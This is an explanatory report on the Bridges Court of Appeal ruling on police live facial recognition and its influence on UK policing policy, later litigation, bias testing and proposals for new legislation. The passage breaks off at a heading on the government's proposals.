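# How the Bridges ruling has influenced facial recognition governance in the UK and abroad

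## What did the Bridges ruling decide, and what did it leave open?

*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* is the first appeal-court decision in England and Wales on live facial recognition (LFR), software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with images of people the police are looking for. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal held unanimously that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, but it did not forbid its use. The court's main objection was that the force's rules left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where to put the cameras. It also faulted the force's written assessment of the risks to people's data, and its failure to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

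### The technology and the two Cardiff deployments

Before deploying LFR, which the judges called automated facial recognition, police prepare a watchlist of images of people they are looking for. The software turns each image into a biometric template, a set of numbers describing the facial features. It then detects each face in the live camera footage, makes a template of it and compares that template with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a fixed threshold triggers an alert. An officer must then compare the two pictures and decide whether they show the same person before colleagues nearby may stop anyone.

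A lower threshold flags more wanted people but also produces more false alerts. Manufacturers usually suggest a value, but most systems let the user change it. The earlier High Court judgment in the same case, *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (Haddon-Cave and Swift, 2019), gave 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% as common targets for the false alarm rate.

South Wales Police led the national trials of live facial recognition (LFR) with Home Office money, using NEC's NeoFace Watch software. The force deployed it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned some 500,000 faces. The system immediately deleted the image and template of anyone who did not match the watchlist, but the force kept the ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days.

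Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, complained about two of these occasions, supported by the campaign group Liberty. The first was on 21 December 2017 in Queen Street, a busy shopping area. The force had loaded three watchlists: one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 suspects, in effect every crime suspect in the force's area. The system produced ten possible matches in eight hours. Eight were correct, and two of those led to arrests.

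The second deployment, on 27 March 2018, covered the entrance to a defence industry exhibition at the Motorpoint Arena, where Bridges had joined a protest. Protesters had caused damage in earlier years and made two hoax bomb calls. The watchlists held six people whom police had arrested at the previous year's event, 347 people wanted on warrants and 161 suspects. There were no false alerts and no arrests. The system matched one person, a woman convicted of making a false bomb report at the previous exhibition. Officers told the event commander she was there and took no further action.

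Bridges was not on either set of watchlists, and nobody stopped him. He could not prove that the cameras had captured him because the footage no longer existed, but the force conceded the point so that the courts could deal with the legal questions. All sides wanted early guidance before any national roll-out.

The Divisional Court, here two judges sitting in the High Court, gave the first ruling in September 2019. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2019), the existing legal regime was adequate and Bridges lost on every ground. Two of the court's findings lasted, however. The first was that the police already have the power to use LFR under the common law, the body of law that judges have built up case by case. Nobody disputed this on appeal. The second was that even momentary scanning interferes with private life, so the police have to justify it. The force had argued that people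 in a public street expect cameras and that the processing was over almost at once. Haddon-Cave and Swift replied that LFR goes much further than taking a photograph, because it extracts information that uniquely identifies a person.

### The five grounds of appeal

| Ground | What Bridges argued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interference with his private life was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights requires | Allowed |
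| 2 | The High Court misjudged proportionality by ignoring the effect on everyone else in the crowd | Dismissed |
| 3 | The data protection impact assessment fell short of section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 | Allowed |
| 4 | The High Court should have decided whether the force had the policy document that section 42 of the same Act requires for sensitive data | Dismissed |
| 5 | The force breached the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 | Allowed |

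Ground 4 failed largely because both deployments took place before the 2018 Act took effect and, by the time of the appeal, the force had already revised its document in line with new guidance from the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. On the three successful grounds, the Court of Appeal's *Order* (2020) contains only declarations that the force had acted unlawfully. It includes no injunction against further use, no damages, and no order for either side to pay the other's costs.

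### Why the rules did not count as law

Article 8 allows a public authority to interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law and is necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. A court considers the legal condition first, and if the police fail it, the court does not go on to ask whether they struck a fair balance. To meet the legal condition, the police need not only a power to act but also rules that are public and understandable, that let people foresee how they could be affected, and that limit officials clearly enough that the use of the power does not depend simply on "the will of those who apply it".

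Both sides accepted that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law behind it must be. The judges therefore had to decide how intrusive LFR is. They judged it more intrusive than the police database in *Catt*, which recorded a peace campaigner's presence at demonstrations, but less intrusive than the practice in *S v United Kingdom*, where police kept the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted.

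South Wales Police wanted LFR treated like photography or CCTV. The judges refused because the technology was new and captured large numbers of people, the vast majority of whom were of no interest to the police. The information was also processed automatically, and data protection law classed it as sensitive, unlike an ordinary photograph. The judges also rejected Bridges's comparison with DNA, since the police in the DNA case had kept people's data without any time limit.

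This scale gives only a rough idea of how precise the law on LFR must be. In *Catt*, the UK Supreme Court had found general data protection law and police guidance sufficient, so LFR presumably needs something more. But the European Court of Human Rights decided *S v United Kingdom*, at the upper end of the scale, on proportionality and never ruled on whether the law was precise enough, so that case sets no standard of precision against which to compare LFR.

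The judges then checked whether each layer of rules was precise enough. The Data Protection Act required, in substance, that the use of the technology be necessary and have a proper policing purpose. The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which the Home Secretary issues and police chiefs must take into account, mentioned facial recognition but had no criteria for watchlists or locations. The last layer was the force's own documents, where the judges found two gaps, which they called the "who question" and the "where question".

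One document said watchlists could include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The first three categories are objective because someone else could check whether a person belongs in them, but the fourth could cover anybody who interested the police. The force's data protection impact assessment left out that fourth category. Its operating procedure dealt with the size of watchlists and the quality of images, but not with who could be on them.

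The force's barrister could point to almost nothing that governed where the cameras could go. The closest was a passage recording that the force had tried LFR at events and venues including concerts, sports fixtures and indoor arenas. The judges read this as a description of past practice that set no limit on future practice. A senior officer would normally make the decision, but this did not help because that officer had no criteria either. Haddon-Cave and Swift had noted that the force generally chose places where it could scan the most faces.

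The court also found the impact assessment deficient because of the flaws in the rules. The assessment was based on the assumption that LFR, used as described, would comply with Article 8, so it did not address the risks created by the wide discretion the rules allowed. Ground 3 therefore added little to ground 1. The judges thought some of the other criticisms of the assessment were unfair.

### What the force did not know about its software

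The equality ruling rests on separate reasoning. The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. It originated in the 1999 report of the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, and the police's handling of it. The duty concerns process, so a public body must think about how a policy could affect different groups and make reasonable enquiries if it does not know.

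Bridges complained that the force had never found out whether NeoFace Watch was biased, though he did not allege that it was. The Divisional Court saw "an air of unreality" in this complaint because nobody had firm evidence of bias in that product. The appeal judges thought this reasoning was backwards, because the purpose of the public sector equality duty is to make an authority look for such evidence.

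The force offered three answers. Dominic Edgell, a police constable, had reviewed 290 alerts and reported no sign of bias. Of the alerts, 66% were false for men and 82% for women, though many of the women's false alerts came from two watchlist faces with very generic features. White northern Europeans made up about 98% of both the true and the false alerts. But these figures describe only the people who set off an alert. Nobody could tell from them whether the software makes more mistakes with one group without also knowing how many people from each group walked past, and the system had deleted that information as a privacy safeguard. A separate test of the software could have avoided this problem.

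The second answer came from Paul Roberts, a manager at the supplier, who stated that the training data held roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that without those details the force could not tell whether the software was biased. The judges did not choose between the two experts. They accepted that a company may have good reason for secrecy, but held that a police force cannot meet its own duty by relying on that secrecy.

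Finally, the force noted that an officer checks every alert. The judges answered that people also make mistakes in recognising faces and that, in any case, a check at the end of the process does not replace the enquiry that the duty requires at the start.

The court did not specify what kind of test would be enough or how large a difference in error rates would be unacceptable. It said it hoped that every force planning to use LFR would do everything reasonable to make sure its software had no racial or gender bias.

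### What the judges declined to require

The remedy for the "who" and "where" gaps was modest. The judges held that a force's local policies can count as "law" under Article 8, provided the force publishes them. They relied on a European case in which a high-security hospital's own policy on secluding patients had been precise enough. The rules did not have to be national, although the judges suggested that the Home Secretary could amend the Code to make local policies more consistent. They declined to design the new rules because they did not want to be "unduly prescriptive", but they gave two pointers. Automatic deletion of non-matches should become a stated requirement, and a clear answer to the "who" question might also settle the "where" question if police put cameras where they had reason to expect people on the watchlist.

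Dan Squires, Bridges's barrister, had asked the High Court for much more. He wanted LFR limited to places such as airports and large public gatherings, watchlists limited to serious criminals at large, specified sources for watchlist images, and a requirement of reasonable suspicion that the people sought might be at the location. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, which upheld London's rewritten policy, Holgate and Farbey (2026) observed that neither court in Bridges had thought these limits necessary. Neither court imposed them, but the appeal judges did name reasonable grounds to expect watchlisted people at the location as an example of what the South Wales documents lacked.

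The judges also refused to consider how LFR might be used in future, and ruled only on the use before them. Squires had asked them to imagine the country's CCTV network connected to the software, so that police could follow a person's movements anywhere. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, welcomed the ruling as recognition that the technology needs clear legal limits, but saw a difficulty with this approach, because surveillance may affect each individual only slightly and still be serious for a whole population.

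Proportionality raises the same difficulty. The judges had already found the interference unlawful, so they did not strictly need to decide ground 2, but they did. They held that the effect on Bridges was negligible, as was the effect on each other passer-by in his position, and that an impact of very little weight does not become heavier because many people share it. They also stressed that he had complained only about his own treatment, and accepted that a challenge to a general policy might call for weighing the effect on everybody. Because no officer had stopped Bridges, the finding does not settle what is proportionate when the software wrongly matches someone and the police detain them.

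In Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), Thomas Yarrow, junior counsel for the Home Secretary, described Liberty's victory as "something of a Pyrrhic one" and pointed out that by not appealing, South Wales Police had denied Bridges the chance of a better result in the Supreme Court. The description is fair on Article 8. It fits the equality ruling less well, because a force has to find out how its software performs to meet the equality duty, and redrafting its policy is not enough.

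A police force could settle the "who" and "where" questions without new legislation, though, by publishing a policy with objective categories of people and real limits on location. Defenders of the existing arrangements cite this as proof that the law already provides for LFR. Those who want a statute object that this leaves the police to write the limits on their own power.

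## How did the Metropolitan Police and other forces respond?

The authorities filled the "who" and "where" gaps with published policies. The Home Office's revised Surveillance Camera Code of Practice took effect in January 2022. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance on LFR in March 2022. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, adopted its current policy in September 2024, which the High Court upheld in April 2026.

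### National rules for local policies

The revised Code follows the Court of Appeal's ruling closely and addresses its objections. Under the Code, a force using LFR should publish the categories of people it will put on watchlists and its criteria for when and where to deploy. It should immediately or almost immediately delete the biometric data of people who do not match, set up a process for authorising deployments, and consider whether the software could disadvantage particular groups. But the Code left each force to choose its own categories and criteria.

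The College's guidance added more detail. Its watchlist categories included suspects, people wanted by the courts and missing people at risk, but also possible victims, witnesses and close associates of someone the police were seeking. This made the rules clearer but not narrow. The judges in Bridges had objected to vagueness, and a long list of categories can meet that objection if each one is defined.

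In October 2022 Evani Radiya-Dixit of the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy published an audit based on stricter standards, drawn partly from Bridges. It covered LFR in London and South Wales, and a phone app that South Wales officers used to identify people they had stopped. All three failed, and Radiya-Dixit called for a ban on police facial recognition in public places. The standards included ethical principles as well as law, so a deployment that failed was not necessarily illegal. The audit also examined early deployments, so it is poor evidence of how forces behaved under the 2022 rules.

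### The Metropolitan Police policy of 2024

The Metropolitan Police first used LFR in 2016 and moved from trials to regular operations in January 2020, seven months before the Bridges appeal ruling. Holgate and Farbey recorded that the force decided on 14 March 2024 to review its policy, before the claimants in a later case went to court on 24 May. In June the force accepted that some passages were unclear and might seem more permissive than it intended, and on 11 September it replaced its original policy documents. The litigation may well have shaped the new text, but it did not start the review. Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group whose director helped bring the case, presents the rewrite as an achievement of the litigation.

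The policy allows LFR only in three situations, or "use cases", each with its own watchlist and location rules.

| Use case | When police may deploy | Who may be on the watchlist | Where the cameras may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hotspots | In a crime hotspot, or where missing people are likely to be | For crime: local suspects in the offence types linked to the hotspot, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, and offenders under public protection arrangements. For missing people: everyone the force is seeking as missing | At the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres |
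| B: protective security | To protect critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence indicates a likely threat to public safety | Mainly people with terrorism, explosives or national security convictions, suspects in serious or dangerous offences, people wanted by the courts, and people under relevant orders or bans | Within about 300 metres of the site or event, or near its transport access points |
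| C: specific intelligence | When intelligence indicates that an eligible person is likely to be at a location | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, offenders under public protection arrangements, missing or vulnerable people, and some victims of serious crime | At that location |

A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. To find hotspots, analysts divide London into hexagons with 200-metre sides. They score each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes caused and the number of days on which crime occurred, then adjust the score for the surrounding hexagons. Officers may also use intelligence or "operational experience" to identify a hotspot, an option the claimants later criticised in court.

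Big Brother Watch welcomed the removal of broad watchlist categories for victims, people at risk of harm and associates of people on the list. The first two remain in narrower form, since use case C still covers victims of serious crime and vulnerable people who need help. The offence types for hotspots are still broad and include theft, drugs, fraud, criminal damage and immigration offences as well as violence.

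Watchlists are also much longer than they were in Cardiff. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, examined 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. The average watchlist held 15,537 people, about seventeen times as many as were on the lists South Wales Police used in Queen Street in 2017.

For each deployment, an officer must apply in writing and supply assessments of its effects on the community, equality and data protection. A separate authorising officer decides whether the deployment is likely to achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefits justify the interference with people's rights. Hospitals, schools, places of worship and polling stations count as especially sensitive locations. Officers must also consider whether cameras could discourage people from joining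 a protest.

The policy is stricter than Bridges on one point. It tells authorising officers that a deployment is less likely to be proportionate if it affects more people. The Court of Appeal had held that a negligible effect on each passer-by does not carry more weight because many people are affected.

The policy also requires the force to delete non-matching templates immediately, as the judges in Bridges had recommended, and watchlists within 24 hours. The force should normally announce deployments in advance and must put up signs at the site. An alert alone does not justify an arrest or search, and officers should normally make further checks first.

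### Testing the software for bias

To meet the equality duty, the Metropolitan Police had to find out how its software performed as well as improve its policy. It therefore commissioned a study from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, which completed the work in March 2023. The laboratory ran footage from real deployments through the software under test conditions. With the alert threshold set at a similarity score of 0.6, the software wrongly matched about 1 in 60,000 people against a watchlist of 1,000, and about 1 in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000.

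Lindsey Chiswick, the officer responsible for LFR at the force, told the High Court that the study had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender in either false or correct matches. Nobody challenged this account, though the judges did not see the report. But the result depends on the threshold. At lower settings, the laboratory found significantly more false matches for Black people than for white or Asian people. A test can also easily miss a real difference between groups when errors are rare, because there are few to compare.

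The force kept the threshold at 0.6 until June 2024 and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. Between January and 10 September 2024, it recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces. None of the 453 alerts from then until the end of the year were false, and it recorded 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025.

The Metropolitan Police's annual report on LFR listed only ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, but eight of them involved Black people, far above the Black share of London's population. This does not prove that the software makes more mistakes with Black faces, because the figure also depends on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlists. The system deletes the data of people who do not match, so the force has the same difficulty interpreting its alerts that South Wales Police had in 2020.

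The laboratory found a much clearer disparity in the software that forces were using for retrospective facial recognition, which compares a stored image with a database, in this case the Police National Database. At one setting, the software produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to test results the Home Office published in December 2025. These figures do not describe LFR in London, which uses a different system. But they support the reasoning in Bridges that a force has to look for bias, and they suggest that it needs to test each product at the settings its officers use.

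### Thompson and Carlo

On 23 February 2024, LFR cameras near London Bridge mistook Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, for his brother. A court wanted the brother for breach of bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. The officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and asked him to prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. According to Big Brother Watch, they held him for more than 20 minutes.

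Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. They first challenged the policy that applied when officers stopped Thompson. The Metropolitan Police then replaced that policy and paid to settle his claim, so the court did not decide whether the old rules were lawful. Its judgment of 21 April 2026 concerns only the September 2024 policy.

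Dan Squires, who had also represented Edward Bridges, argued that the new policy still left officers too free to choose locations. He said "operational experience" was too subjective a basis for declaring an area a crime hotspot. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, disagreed. The experience must indicate that an area is in the top quarter for crime or for rising crime, and they took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of London rather than one officer's hunch. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but a claim based on experience is still harder for an outsider to test than one based on crime data.

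The claimants also tried to show how little the policy restricted the police. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, first calculated that officers could use the hotspot rules to deploy in 85% of the Metropolitan Police area. He reduced this to 62% after limiting the analysis to roads and paths. The force's own analysts calculated that hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts where cameras could physically stand covered 7.6%. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. In their view, the size of the area a policy covers does not determine whether it leaves officers' decisions arbitrary.

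Squires's main argument, however, was that the hotspot rules did not require a connection between the people sought and the location of the cameras. Someone who lived and offended in south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east. Anya Proops, the force's barrister, accepted that three hotspot categories have no necessary link to the location: suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and offenders under public protection arrangements. The judges thought this did not matter because, once a watchlist can locate some people, adding more names does not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by.

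That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the test results recorded in the same judgment, in which a watchlist ten times as long produced about ten times as many false matches. Extra names may make little difference to someone whose data the system deletes immediately, but they raise the chance that police will stop an innocent person, as they stopped Thompson.

The EHRC, which intervened in the case, accepted that responsible use of LFR could help prevent crime, but wanted the court to reconsider how intrusive the technology is. It pointed to the scale of the scanning, which reached 1.7 million people in the 130 deployments its statistician examined, and to the possible effect on protests. The judges found no evidence that the technology had changed significantly since Bridges, and kept to the Court of Appeal's assessment. If they had agreed that LFR had become more intrusive, they would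 have required more precise rules.

Under the same standard, the Metropolitan Police's policy fared better than South Wales's. Unlike the South Wales documents, it had clear rules on both watchlists and locations, tied to a limited set of purposes and a compulsory proportionality assessment. Holgate and Farbey called this "a long way from Bridges" and noted that Squires had not identified any specific missing safeguard.

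The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached the equality duty. Squires suggested that officers might deploy LFR disproportionately in areas where many people from ethnic minorities live, but the judges said he had "no more than faintly asserted" the point. The ruling therefore establishes that the rules are clear enough to count as law, but not that scanning on this scale is justified or that the force has done enough to prevent discrimination.

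William Page, a teaching fellow at Birmingham Law School, criticised this narrow scope on the legal blog Inforrm. He called the lack of a proper discrimination argument a missed opportunity, and noted that nobody had asked the court whether the force needed to use LFR for all the offences on its list. He also pointed to evidence that the force had used the same watchlist at different locations, although it is supposed to prepare one for each deployment. The judges accepted that this might have happened, but treated it as a question of how officers applied the policy, which was not before them. They also declined to consider the consequences of permanent cameras, which they regarded as speculation.

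Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch was raising money for the case by the end of April 2026. No decision on permission to appeal had been announced by early December.

### From vans to fixed cameras and phones

The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025. Big Brother Watch put the number of faces scanned in London in 2025 at 4.2 million, roughly eight times as many as South Wales Police may have scanned in its two years of trials. Most London deployments used mobile cameras, but the force then tried cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, south London. Staff monitored these cameras remotely, and officers were nearby to make stops.

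Over six months, more than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The figure shows that the cameras can lead officers to people they want to find, but not how many of those arrested were later convicted or would have been found anyway.

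The force has also linked the Croydon cameras to a fall in local crime. Comparing crime before and after the cameras were installed cannot show that they caused the fall, because other police activity may have contributed and some offenders may have moved elsewhere. Figures from similar areas without cameras would make the claim easier to assess.

Other forces have had mixed results. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) reports that British Transport Police, which covers the railways, scanned more than half a million faces in a London trial that produced one false match and no arrests. The trial scanned more faces than the Croydon pilot, so the number of faces scanned is evidently a poor guide to the number of arrests. The choice of location and watchlist probably matters more, so the "who" and "where" questions are important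 for effectiveness as well as legality.

In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that policing would fail if police were not allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). Liberty, which had supported Bridges, wanted the force to stop using LFR until the government's promised law was in place. Its director, Akiko Hart, told Foot that safeguards should have come before the cameras (*Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, 2026). The force still planned to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December (Crow's Nest, *Met Police deploys live facial recognition*, 2026).

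The 2024 policy is harder to apply to permanent cameras than to vans. An authorising officer can weigh the case for scanning a street for a few hours against the effect on the people likely to be there. That judgement is more difficult when the cameras are always in place, particularly on a shopping street where the crowd and the reasons for scanning it may change from day to day. The policy still applies to each deployment, but no court has considered whether it adequately controls this kind of use.

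In November 2026 the force began a six-month trial of facial recognition on officers' phones. *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (Crow's Nest, 2026) reports that 100 officers can photograph suspects without consent and compare the pictures with a million custody images, which police take of people they arrest. Big Brother Watch (2026) condemned the scans as intrusive. They affect far fewer people than a street camera because an officer chooses each person, but that choice also changes the "who" question. Rules for LFR mainly have to limit whom the police may look for, while rules for phone scans must also limit whom an officer may scan. The 2024 policy on live cameras was not written for that decision.

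## How did the ruling feed the case for a new law in Britain?

Police forces could fill the "who" and "where" gaps themselves, so the Bridges ruling did not require Parliament to act. The idea of a new law also predated the ruling. In July 2019 a House of Commons committee called for an independent review of how the authorities use and keep biometric data, which includes fingerprints, DNA profiles and facial templates. That November the Conservative Party's election manifesto promised that police would use biometrics "within a strict legal framework". In Bridges, a senior court found the existing rules inadequate, and ministers and campaigners drew opposite lessons from that finding. In November 2026 a Labour government announced that it would legislate.

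### The Ryder Review

The government had not replied to the MPs after six months, so the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, commissioned the review itself in January 2020, seven months before the Court of Appeal ruled. Matthew Ryder, a senior barrister, was asked to lead it, examine how biometric data is governed in England and Wales, and recommend reforms. *The Ryder Review* (Ryder, 2022) drew partly on interviews with 24 people between September 2020 and February 2021, including ministers, regulators, police officers and campaigners.

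None of them was satisfied with the existing legal framework. Nearly all wanted legislation, though Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police thought guidance on LFR would be enough. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner at the time, who oversaw public bodies' use of cameras, was "unimpressed" that police believed they only had to publish guidance. Chris Todd, a senior officer at West Midlands Police, wanted legislation because police had to apply older laws to the new technology case by case.

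Ryder made ten recommendations. The central one was for a statute covering biometric technology in general, so that Parliament would not have to pass another law when police adopted voice or gait recognition. Before trying a system on the public, an organisation would have to publish assessments of its effects on equality and privacy, check its accuracy, and show that using it was necessary and proportionate. Public bodies would also have to consult a national ethics board. The board could not veto a plan, but a public body that rejected its advice would have to publish its reasons before going ahead. The same safeguards would apply to software that sorts people into categories such as race or sex without identifying them.

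Ryder also wanted binding codes of practice, most urgently for LFR. The model was Scotland, where police must comply with the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's code. The commissioner can issue a compliance notice to a force that breaches it, and ignoring the notice is contempt of court. Police chiefs in England and Wales only have to take the Surveillance Camera Code into account. Oversight needed reform too, because regulators' roles overlapped and police witnesses found it hard to know whom to ask for advice. Even within the Home Office, one minister was responsible for biometrics and another for facial matching.

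The most contentious recommendation was to suspend LFR in public places until both the statute and the code were in force. This went much further than the Court of Appeal, which had left South Wales Police free to resume deployments under better rules. Ryder accepted that the College of Policing's new guidance might be useful in the meantime, but worried that the bodies writing such guidance disagreed on basic points, including what Bridges meant. Ministers did not impose a suspension, and police use of LFR grew.

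Ryder compared the position with the history of police DNA retention. Parliament changed the law in 2001 so that police could keep the DNA of people who had not been convicted. The European Court of Human Rights condemned the practice in 2008, and Parliament passed new limits in 2012. The comparison is a useful warning about delay, and it also helps to explain why Bridges did not lead to a statute as directly. Parliament had passed the law behind the DNA database, whereas the faults in Bridges were in a Home Office code and one force's documents, which officials and police could rewrite without going to Parliament.

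### Two readings of the same judgment

Ryder's team asked every witness about Bridges and was surprised that some, including government ministers, believed the Court of Appeal had found the use of LFR lawful.

Ryder traced this belief to two mistakes. Some witnesses knew the police had a common law power to use LFR and assumed that using it must therefore be lawful. But a public body can have a power and still exercise it unlawfully, and South Wales Police had done so because its rules did not meet the standard in Article 8. Others thought the force had not "broken" any law, overlooking the Article 8 finding and the court's criticism of the force's impact assessments.

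Ryder was plainly right on this point, since the court had declared the force's conduct unlawful on three grounds. But the judgment better supports a more modest version of the ministers' view, because the judges accepted that published policies could count as law and did not say that Parliament had to fill the gaps.

The Ryder Review sometimes overstates the ruling's support for a new statute. It cites Bridges as showing that the legal framework for LFR was inadequate, which was true of the rules the court examined. It also says the judges recommended national consistency, when they only suggested that the Home Secretary could use the Code to make local policies more alike. Nothing in the ruling explains why an improved Code would not be enough.

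The strength of each reading also changed over time. When Ryder interviewed the ministers, the Home Office had not yet revised the Code and the College had not issued its guidance, so there was little basis to say that Bridges had approved the existing framework. By April 2026, when the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy in *Thompson and Carlo*, ministers could cite a ruling that local rules were sufficient, at least in London.

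The better arguments for a statute therefore do not depend on showing that police are acting unlawfully. Two lawyers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, told Ryder that the existing system let people sue after their rights had been breached but gave them too little protection beforehand. Liberty objected that the Court of Appeal had assessed the intrusion on each individual and overlooked the effect on groups. A statute could address both problems by requiring checks before deployment and making police consider the effect on the whole crowd. It would also make Parliament responsible for setting the limits on police use of facial recognition.

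### The Lords committee and the government's refusal

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee reached a similar conclusion after a wider inquiry into AI and other technologies in the justice system. Its members were "taken aback" by how many tools police and others were using without proper oversight. In *Technology rules?*, published on 30 March 2022, the committee counted more than 30 public bodies, initiatives and programmes with some role in governing these technologies. Each of the 43 police forces in England and Wales could buy whatever tools it chose.

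The committee wanted primary legislation to set general principles, with more detailed regulations underneath. It also proposed a mandatory register of algorithms and a duty of candour for police about their tools. UKAuthority's *Lords committee calls for better oversight of AI in justice system* reports that the committee thought it virtually impossible, without a register, to find out where and how particular algorithms were used, or to challenge them. According to Connelly's *‘A new Wild West’*, the committee also wanted a national body to set strict scientific and quality standards and certify products before police could use them.

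Under the Court of Appeal's ruling, each police force has to check its software for bias, even when the supplier keeps the details secret. Certification would have addressed this problem, because a national body with access to the product could have tested it once for every force.

The UK Government's *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"* (2022) followed on 23 June, a few days before the Ryder Review came out. Ministers rejected most of the main proposals because they thought existing laws and regulators already provided adequate checks. They also argued that certification could create false confidence in a product. The second argument has some force, since a facial recognition system's error rate depends on the alert threshold and the watchlist as well as the software. But certification could account for this by testing products under the conditions in which police use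 them.

The Institute published its own proposals alongside the Ryder Review. In *Countermeasures*, Chang (2022) drew on the Institute's public engagement research and the legal work to argue for new legislation on biometric technologies, but this did not persuade the government at the time.

In January 2024 the Lords committee wrote about the subject again, this time to James Cleverly, then Home Secretary. It accepted that LFR could be valuable to the police, but questioned whether its use had a clear legal basis and called for legislation. By then the revised Code and the College's guidance had been in place for about two years, so the committee was criticising the arrangements that were meant to address the Bridges ruling. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar argument in *An Eye on the Future*. It described the rules on biometrics as fragmented, doubted that they provided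 a secure legal basis for police LFR, and recommended a single law with an independent regulator and stricter duties for riskier uses.

### The Home Office consultation

The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework on 4 December 2025. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, still maintained that existing law allowed the police to use facial recognition, but she now argued that they needed a more specific framework to use it at "significantly greater scale".

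In its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), the Home Office said the existing legal basis for police facial recognition was common law powers and a "patchwork" of equality, human rights and data protection laws, together with police guidance. Croydon residents who wanted to understand why police could scan faces on their high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's policy, legal documents and impact assessments. Officials concluded that this complexity made police less confident about expanding their use of the technology and the public less confident that police would use it responsibly.

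The consultation paper welcomed the Ryder Review and the Institute's 2025 report but did not mention Bridges. The ruling's influence is still easy to see in the paper's aims. One was a framework that would let people foresee how police would use the technology and their data, which is close to the Article 8 test. Another was to limit decision-makers' discretion over when police may use facial recognition and who may be on a watchlist. This largely overlaps with the "who" and "where" questions, although a rule about when police may use LFR need not specify where.

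The Home Office proposed that an assessment of the interference with privacy should consider how many people a search would affect. It departed from the ruling on this point, as the Metropolitan Police's policy had already done. A statute could require every force to consider the number of people affected.

The Home Office also published a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. About 88% thought police use of LFR would be acceptable against terrorism, but only 56% said the same of antisocial behaviour. For crime in general, 24% said it was always acceptable and 8% said it never was. These answers suggest support for limits based on the seriousness of the offence, which Bridges's lawyers had asked for but the courts did not impose.

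The Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Most of the organisations that published their views agreed that legislation was needed, but for different reasons. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) stressed that facial recognition had spread through police forces and private companies without any specific law. This is compatible with the Home Office's claim that a legal basis existed, since general laws can apply to a technology they do not mention. The disagreement was over whether general laws were enough to justify using facial recognition until a specific law was in place.

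The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) focused on the scope of the law. It wanted rules for any tool that identifies, monitors, profiles or draws inferences about people for law enforcement, whatever technology the tool uses. It wanted those rules to apply to local authorities and the tax and benefits departments as well as the police. The trade association techUK also wanted clear and consistent regulation, but emphasised that it would help maintain public support for the technology.

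William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was more concerned with enforcement. His *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (Webster, 2026) called for a "meaningful regulatory regime" to put principles such as necessity into practice. In June, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter setting out what they considered the minimum human rights protections, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports.

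### What the government proposed

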